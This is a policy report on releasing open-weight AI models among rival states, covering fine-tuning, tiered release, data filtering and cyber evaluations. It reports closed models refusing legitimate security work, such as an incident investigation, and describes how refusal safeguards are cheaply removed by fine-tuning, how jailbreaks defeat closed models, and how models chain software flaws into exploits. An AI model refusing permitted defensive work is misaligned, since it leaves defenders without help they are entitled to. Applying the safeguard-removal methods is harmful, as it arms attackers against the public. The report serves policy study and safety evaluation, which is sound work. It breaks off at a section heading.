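# Releasing open-weight AI models when rival states share no safety rules

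## What open-weight release is and what rules it meets

An open-weight model is an AI system whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run. The developer puts the files on a public website, usually with a licence, and cannot take them back afterwards. Chinese and American companies release such models every few months, and the best of them are fairly close to the best models that other companies keep on their own servers. Military rivals can download the files as easily as anyone else, and no agreement between governments covers their publication.

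### Weights, and what goes out with them

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers. They start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the predictions are good. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone who has those files and a fairly ordinary program to run them has the model, without having paid to train it.

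Someone who has a model's weights can also train it further, which developers call fine-tuning. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning might teach a model the vocabulary of insurance claims. It can also undo a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, since that habit came from earlier training.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users send text to the developer's computers through an app or a programming interface (API) and get text back.

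"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", though journalists and companies often use the two interchangeably. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves it for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can reproduce the model or study how it was made. Very few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that sets the standard for open-source software, and found that none disclosed its training data as the definition requires. The weights are enough for someone who only wants to run or alter a model, but the missing data matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what went into it, such as a defence ministry worried that a foreign developer trained in some hidden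 behaviour.

Developers release the weights with a licence. Some licences are permissive. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Others set conditions. Lambert lists revenue thresholds (a company selling access to the Kimi K3 model needs a separate agreement above 20 million dollars), branding requirements, and acceptable-use policies that forbid certain applications. Courts have tested few of these terms. A licence is a contract, and it restrains only people the developer can identify and sue, which excludes foreign intelligence services.

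### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model sees every request and can scan for signs of misuse, ban a customer, retrain the model when somebody finds a way around its refusals, and switch the model off. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people run. It can still release a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or optimise directly for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Developers therefore have to check for these risks before release. OpenAI used its own training tools to fine-tune the larger model for dangerous biological and cyber tasks, and its internal safety group concluded that the model still stayed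 below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. Such a test covers only the attacks the developer thinks of and the techniques that exist at the time, but the weights stay in circulation for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Some protection survives publication because a newly downloaded model still has the refusals it learned in training, and removing them takes some effort and skill. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, assumes that well-resourced adversaries remove these refusals easily but that the refusals still deter some casual misusers. Nobody has measured how many they deter.

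Keeping a model closed does not guarantee control over it, because users find ways around hosted safeguards and weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted release (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). Solaiman treats openness as a gradient that runs from fully closed systems through hosted access and downloadable weights to full openness. A model's actual place on that gradient can differ from the one its developer intended.

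### Downloadable and usable

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them at about 4 bits each, or half a byte, which gives

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is a little bigger, at 1.56 terabytes according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), mostly because the 4-bit format also needs a scaling factor for each small block of weights. It fits on a pocket-sized portable drive.

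Running K3 at a reasonable speed, however, requires holding its weights in the fast memory of accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Data-centre GPUs commonly have 80 gigabytes of memory, so twenty of them would hold K3 with almost no room left to work in. K3 is also a "mixture of experts", which means it consists largely of 896 sub-networks per layer and uses only 16 of them for any one fragment of text. This design saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory, because the next fragment may need a different 16. It also makes the speed of the links between chips important. In its announcement of K3, Moonshot, publishing as Kimi (2026), recommended tightly linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, which cost millions of dollars.

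gpt-oss needs far less hardware than K3. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the larger version, with about 120 billion parameters, runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and the smaller one runs on devices with 16 gigabytes of memory, which includes many laptops. Both K3 and gpt-oss are "open weight", but a small hospital could run only gpt-oss on its own premises.

The gap is narrower than these two cases suggest, because smaller models have become good and people can rent access to large ones. In *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 341 on a general index of capability. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 with 180 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many. At 4 bits each, its weights would take up 90 gigabytes and fit on two GPUs. The same ranking lists eighteen companies that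 sell access to K3.1 Pro by the token. These companies can monitor and ban customers, but they are not the developer and need not follow its rules. Customers who rent bare machines and install the weights themselves have more privacy.

Someone running the weights also needs other software to turn them into a working tool. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who says much of the danger lies in the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model open files, run code and act by itself over many steps.

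These requirements filter users by money and skill, but not by purpose. An army or intelligence service can buy or otherwise obtain 64 accelerators. The hardware requirement shuts out small organisations and individuals, some of whom are criminals but many of whom are not.

### From nine months to the same day

Withholding weights on safety grounds goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by present standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only the smallest version. The company explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that people might use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. The full model, with 1.5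 billion parameters, came out in November.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. When OpenAI published the last version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and conceded that motivated actors can build such models even if nobody releases one. People have disagreed ever since about whether the delay was a sensible precaution or failed to slow anyone down.

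Commey sets GPT-2 beside four later releases:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters, largest version | Wait for the largest weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI (US) | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 264 days |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 405 billion | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 671 billion | none |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | about 120 billion | none |
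| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 11 days |

Commey picked these five to illustrate different routes to release, so they cannot establish a trend. Moonshot, in the last row, opened hosted access to K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It said it was using the eleven days to work with hosting companies and open-source maintainers so that the model would run reliably. OpenAI, by contrast, delayed GPT-2 for months and spent that time on research into misuse.

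### Who publishes and who withholds at the end of 2026

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis index (Artificial Analysis's own page lists it at 341). The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368, and K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed leaders. The twelve large open models at the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking come from nine developers, all Chinese, including Tencent, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi.

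That ranking predates Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. Raschka puts Ergo at 323, the best of any American open-weight model. The test results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show that a single score can mislead. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the leading open model, K3.1 Pro, got 77.9 per cent and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra got 71.2. On a test of scientific work in a terminal, K3.1 Pro got 35.7, about half of GPT-6 Astra's 67.9, and Ergo got 21.3.

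OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of smaller ones (gpt-oss and the Gemma series), so they decide model by model. Meta became known in the field for its open Llama models, but The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that Muse Spark was the company's first without open weights. Meta changed course again in August 2026. Fortune (2026) described the launch of Muse Glimmer, a family of open models for laptops, along with a plan to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and a long essay in which Mark Zuckerberg presented American open models as an answer to the Chinese ones. American companies now cite competition with China as a reason to publish weights, though others use it to argue for withholding them.

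### The states on the receiving end

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. The definition covers some fairly old weapons. Many navies have automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, dates from the 1990s, and Israel has exported it to China and India, among others. The United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea all build weapons with considerable autonomy. In the war in Ukraine, both sides use cheap drones that steer themselves over the last stretch after jamming has cut the radio link. Most of these fall just outside the definition because a person has already chosen the target.

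An offensive cyber unit is a military or intelligence organisation that breaks into foreign computer systems to spy, steal, disrupt or destroy. Dozens of states have one. The best known belong to the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel, Iran and North Korea. Iran and North Korea have no AI developer near the frontier, and published weights could be the quickest way for such states to get a capable model.

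Writers on AI policy call these states' situation fragmentation, which here means that governments have separate and conflicting policies and none has bound itself to the others on weight release. The two most important governments, the United States and China, both favour open models for their own ends. Commey, who compared their policies up to July 2026, found that the United States supports open-weight models at home and among allies while restricting exports of advanced chips to China. China promotes open-source communities abroad, especially in poorer countries. At home, it requires public AI services to meet content rules, undergo security assessments and file their algorithms, but it exempts research and internal use. The European Union regulates developers of general-purpose models directly and exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork unless a model poses what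 its AI Act calls systemic risk.

These rules have limited reach abroad. American chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, as Commey points out, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public services give Beijing no power over copies of a model abroad. An American policy of encouraging open models gives American defenders and foreign militaries the same files.

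### Three positions and five questions

Most people who have considered this situation hold one of three views. Some want governments or developers to withhold the weights of models above some level of danger, because publication is permanent and gives dangerous capabilities to people who could not have built such a model themselves. Others want release to continue, because capable adversaries will get equivalent models anyway, while defenders, researchers and smaller countries would go without. A third group holds that no state can restrict release alone, because developers under another government will publish, so a limit would require rival governments to act together.

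They part on five questions, most of them at least partly empirical:

1. Whom does withholding a model delay, and by how long?
2. What do downloadable weights add to a state's military power, beyond what it has already or could get by other means?
3. In cyber conflict, do they help attackers more than defenders?
4. Can law stop a developer from publishing weights, or stop people from passing them on?
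5. Can rival governments agree on limits, and could each check that the others keep them?

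## The case for restricting release

People who want to restrict release argue that nobody can take back published weights and that anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. They add that any army, intelligence service or armed group can get the same model, and that no common rule limits what it does with it. They conclude that a developer should have to show that publishing a dangerous model is safe before doing so, because nobody can do much about it afterwards.

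### The argument

Irreversibility matters because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it next month, and the public loses a month of use. A developer who wrongly publishes one has no second chance. So when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, waiting has some value, provided the wait turns something up. Write q for the chance that a month of further testing reveals a serious danger, H for the harm that withholding would then prevent, and B for the benefits lost in that month. Waiting is worthwhile if

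q × H > B.

If q is 1 in 100 and B is 10 million dollars, H has to exceed a billion dollars to justify withholding the model. A model that helps people make pathogens or shut down power grids could easily cause that much harm. But H includes only the harm that withholding prevents. If an adversary can use another model instead, H may be close to zero, however terrible the attack would be. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over whether adversaries have such an alternative.

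Testing rarely settles whether a model is safe to release. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That same month, after extensive evaluation, Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic kept the weights, it can still tighten the safeguards if that risk proves real, which a developer could not do for copies of an open-weight model that others had already downloaded.

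Refusal training is one of the safeguards that remain after a model's weights are published, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes subverting current safeguards as trivial. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports an Anthropic analysis that put the cost at about 1,200 dollars for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026. Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to spend even that. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already carries thousands of versions with the refusals removed, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel).

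The third claim, about who receives the weights, probably matters most for states such as Iran and North Korea, which have hackers who could use a strong model but no laboratory that could build one.

Licence terms don't make up for the lack of shared safety rules. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama for military work although its licence prohibited that, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. Developers don't share a standard for release either. In May 2025, Anthropic put extra protections around Claude Opus 4 because it might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same month, DeepSeek updated its open R1 model, which outscored Opus 4 on a general index of capability. This shows that one company's caution doesn't restrict what another publishes,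 though it doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because a general index is a poor measure of skill with pathogens.

### Who holds this view

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His objection is limited to dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't apply to most open models.

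The CFG authors are milder. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, and they expect most models to pass.

The large American closed-model companies also argue for restraint. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August 2026 about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, which used to complain mainly about theft of its intellectual property, now names safety as its main worry about open weights. Both companies sell access to models that compete with free open-weight ones, so they would profit from limits on release. Their measurements may still be right, but it's useful to also have measurements from people without a competing product.

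Z.ai, which publishes some of the strongest open models, has accepted a small part of the case for restricting release. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

### Tiered release

The CFG report has the most developed proposal, a tiered release system in which people's access to a model depends on how dangerous testers find it to be. This allows several kinds of release rather than only open or closed.

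| Access | Who gets it | When it applies | Existing parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open download | Anyone | The model stays below the danger threshold | Most open-weight models today |
| Verified download | Credentialed researchers who meet security standards | The model exceeds the threshold but has clear scientific value | dbGaP and UK Biobank, which hold genetic and medical data |
| Sandbox | Vetted users, who can work with the model but never hold its weights | Research for which handing over the weights is too risky | University and company AI sandboxes |
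| No release | Nobody outside | No arrangement makes release safe | None |

Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. Britain's already works with "safety cases", in which a developer states a precise claim about safety and must support it with evidence and argument. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure would help write the threat scenarios. Their model for this is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews whether new chemistry undermines the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also pair the institutes with intelligence agencies, so that classified knowledge of real attackers informs the tests without becoming public. Developers would prepare a plan for staged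 release and pay for the access systems.

The scheme is still an outline because it lacks thresholds, which are the hard part. The institutes also have different priorities. The CFG paper describes Britain's as committed to frontier risks, Singapore's as more interested in particular applications, and the American one's direction as uncertain. It favors formal international standards eventually, but predicts that they will come too slowly.

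Verified download is riskier for model weights than for medical records, because a leaked record mostly harms one patient, while leaked weights make the model available to everyone. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking its copy through theft or carelessness. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With two hundred, it is 87 per cent. So verified download can work for a small group, but it can't replace open release for universities in general.

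### Licences and waiting periods

Under a licensing law, a regulator would decide whether a developer could release a model. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would register developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and make their licences conditional on testing before deployment, risk management and incident reporting.

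Withdrawing a licence makes sense for a hosted service, which the company can switch off. For weights, a licence has force only before publication, so the regulator would have to get each decision right the first time. Existing oversight leaves this gap open. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have acknowledged restriction of open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for invoking it. The voluntary framework under which the White House reviews certain closed models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open ones in the summer of 2026. Such reviews therefore reached the models that developers could still withdraw and missed the ones they couldn't. (Whether a licensing law could actually stop publication is a separate legal question.)

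A lighter measure is a defender-first window, which gives selected defenders the model before everyone else so they can use it to find and fix flaws. Z.ai tried this with GLM-5.3. On 14 August, the company announced that it would delay the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay, then released the 320-billion-parameter model under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws.

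*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months. Two weeks is short by comparison. Large software vendors can fix a serious flaw in that time, but hospitals and water companies often take far longer to install the fix. Whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the safeguards, Anthropic's $1,200 figure for the cost of removing them came a month after the weights were released.

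### Describing the attacker

All of these schemes depend on a judgement about who might misuse the model, and developers tend to leave this vague. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers as of April 2026. Magic, an American coding company, was unusually specific. Its policy describes a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and a million dollars' worth of computing on breaking critical infrastructure. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker for either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published nothing of the kind, even though they can't correct a mistake once they have released a model's weights.

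Zhang proposes that developers write a profile of each attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan before seeing the data. The profile covers the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field (virology, say), organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and available time.

The details of an attacker profile change test results. Evaluators often report "pass@k", which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model might look harmless at five attempts and dangerous at a hundred. Which number matters depends on whether the attacker has the money to keep trying and can risk being noticed. A profile also makes it harder for a developer to respond to an awkward result by assuming a weak attacker. It doesn't determine how much risk to accept, and Zhang leaves that question and the design of staged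 release to others.

### An imagined model in the tiers

A laboratory might want to publish a new programming model with 300 billion parameters that can find unknown flaws in web browsers and sometimes turn them into working attacks.

To test a model, a safety institute writes profiles of two possible attackers. One is a ransomware gang with five members, $50,000 and a few weeks. The other is the cyber unit of a middling state, with forty skilled staff, $3 million and a year, but no ability to train such a model from scratch. The institute then gives one team of testers the gang's budget and another the unit's, and lets both alter the model however they like. Suppose the first team can break into badly maintained servers, and the second can produce a new browser attack every month. Existing open models already make the server break-ins possible, but not the browser attacks.

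The danger threshold might be "produces new attacks on widely used software with little expert help". This model exceeds it, which rules out open download. Verified download to ten security laboratories is possible, but it carries that 10 per cent chance of a leak each year. In a sandbox, browser makers could use the model to search their own code while the releasing laboratory logs every request. A hospital that wanted to run the model on its own premises could not do so, and a university in a country whose credentials the releasing laboratory doesn't recognise would have no access.

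After three months, the browser makers have fixed the flaws the model found, and the laboratory asks to publish the model. The three-month window has made release less harmful, but the model still exceeds the threshold because it can find flaws in next year's code and in machines whose owners haven't installed the fixes. It might no longer exceed the threshold if a foreign developer has meanwhile published an equally capable model, because this release would then add almost nothing to anyone's abilities. The institute would have to decide whether its threshold applies to the danger of the model itself or only to the danger its release adds.

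### Fine-tuning a model for harm before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work in detail. Earlier developers had mostly tested whether the released model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it.

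The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking exercises.

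The training improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The altered gpt-oss beat o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, by one point on one internal test and scored below it on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, and the company concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already public.

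The hacking version barely improved after training on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. Its gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error. On five simulated networks that required many steps in sequence, every model tested scored zero unless the researchers supplied hints. Most failures came from poor management of time and tools, which further hacking practice did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-funded group searching open-source code on its own machines could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden in a live network could not. Zhang's profiles would make this sort of distinction explicit.

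The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. The training data included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the surrounding software was simple. The researchers didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could make public models highly dangerous without any single release looking significant. A tier system that considers only the danger each release adds would approve the whole series.

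OpenAI's test had no outside oversight either, and no other developer was required to run a similar one. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### GLM-5.2 and its successor

The cyber results for gpt-oss were soon out of date. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI. CAISI rated the model's cyber ability on a par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

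SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks and found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, leaving the cyber comparison between the two models incomplete. Z.ai had not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2.

A refusal rate of zero may be less serious than it sounds. OpenAI's gpt-oss never refused on the company's own cyber tests, and o3 refused 0.7 per cent of the time, perhaps because hacking exercises look like legitimate security work. Refusals also do little to stop a capable attacker, who can get round them by hosting the model, as CAISI noted in its assessment. Closed models have weaknesses too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat refusals across many topics) in xAI's Grok 4.5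 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the companies can patch those. Still, the SaferAI result shows that a casual misuser of GLM-5.2 didn't face even the weak obstacle that a developer can leave in place. The pattern may be general, since *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a December comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

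GLM-5.3, which came out two months after GLM-5.2, is a stronger reason for restriction. Vonk reports that Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had declined to release publicly because of its hacking ability. The testers asked each model to build complete attacks from known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on these tasks, which fits CAISI's view that those two were about equal.

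One of the researchers also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but its claims are specific, and anyone with enough hardware can check them because the model's weights are public.

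### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This might let them publish models that would otherwise fall into a restricted tier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text).

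The researchers' filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The stricter version discarded all of these, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A gentler version, used only in the final phase of training, used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biological threats, they did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately, but somewhat better when they could compare the options.

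The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This is probably because ordinary safety training hides knowledge in the model that a little further training can uncover, whereas the filtered models never acquired that knowledge.

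OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing only part of a model's biology training data doesn't make it worse at biology. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as one trained on the full amount.

Filtering has a major weakness, however. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model had no trouble using a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool can look up much of what the filter removed. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The experiments also tested small models on multiple-choice questions, which is very different from having a current model plan laboratory work.

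Filtering training data probably wouldn't do much to prevent cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. But finding a flaw in a browser takes general skill at reading and writing code, which is what most customers want from the model. A developer could leave out collections of known exploits, but probably couldn't remove the skill without ruining the product.

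### States that can put it back

The main objection to leaving material out of a model is that a state can put it back, since it has virologists, hackers, classified archives and money. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which cost on the order of $100 to rent. They concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands, and they think the bottleneck is good data. The collection of 24,453 documents they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make. That is a serious obstacle for a terrorist cell but a negligible expense for a defence ministry.

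Supporters of these safeguards reply that they mean to stop weaker actors, whom a model helps most. Zhang cites a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. Denying that help to people who can't recreate it has some value, even if it doesn't affect any army.

Safeguards that take skill to remove stop unskilled users only as long as skilled people don't share the models they alter. Hobbyists already strip refusals out of models and upload the results, which anyone can then use. Nobody has shown the same happening to a model whose training data was well filtered, and a state that spent money restoring the missing knowledge would have reasons to keep the result secret. But a single public copy would be enough to give unskilled users access to that knowledge.

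The objection is also much stronger against filters and refusals than against withholding the weights altogether, because an attacker needs the weights to retrain the model. OpenAI imagined an attacker for gpt-oss that had money and skilled staff but couldn't build the model itself, which is a fair description of a mid-level cyber power. Such a state can undo any safeguard built into weights it has downloaded. If the developer never publishes the weights, the state has to steal them, rent access to the model under a false name, or wait for another developer to publish an equally good one.

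## The case for continuing to release

People who want release to continue make four main arguments. Open weights help the people who defend computer systems. They give governments without a leading laboratory a model to run on their own machines. They keep the world's programmers from settling on a rival country's models. Finally, no company or government can suddenly take open weights away. These arguments differ in their evidence and in the range of models they cover, so a good reason to publish a translation model may not justify publishing one that writes browser attacks.

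### Inspection and defence

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, argues that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Publishing the weights also lets many more researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories concede that weights leave the developer's control and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

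Closed models' refusals strengthen this argument. A model that won't explain how an attack works refuses the victim as well as the attacker, since both ask the same questions. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites Hugging Face, which used an open model to investigate a break-in in July 2026 after Claude models refused much of the work. SaferAI's testers also ran into refusals with Opus 4.7. Open models also benefit people who use closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers frequently adopt safety practices that researchers worked out on open-weight models.

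The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, but dangerous abilities in a model are harder to fix than software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in Linux can correct the faulty line and send the correction to everyone. When people discover a dangerous ability in a model, they usually can't tell which weights produce it, and copies already downloaded will keep it, so the discovery mostly helps whoever trains the next model.

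Attackers can also inspect and use the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes banning open models because he considers a ban protectionist and ineffective, but he disputed the letter's claim about defence. He thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

The best evidence supporters offer can also be used to argue against release. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by running older open-weight models in parallel. Their task may have been easier, since they knew which code to search. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, considers this a success for openness because independent researchers could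 reproduce the work and share it. But a criminal group could run the same models in the same way.

None of these three statements measures whether defenders gain more than attackers. That would require comparing the flaws that defenders fixed because they had open models with the flaws that attackers exploited for the same reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that researchers struggle to track the spread, use and impact of open models because people run them in many places, without a central service. Supporters of release value this independence, but it makes both the benefits and the harms hard to count.

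### Who signed the letter

The open-weights letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. By 2 August the list had grown to 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

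Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome the pressure on prices. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money helps predict which side it takes. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since they sell mostly closed models but signed within days. Forlini suspects that OpenAI worries about the government deciding which models companies may offer. A few weeks later, OpenAI's president warned about the cyber skills of open-weight models.

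The companies that want restraint also have commercial motives. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says extra scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Commercial motives explain much of the disagreement between companies, but they are of little use in judging who is right.

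### Weights that a government can run itself

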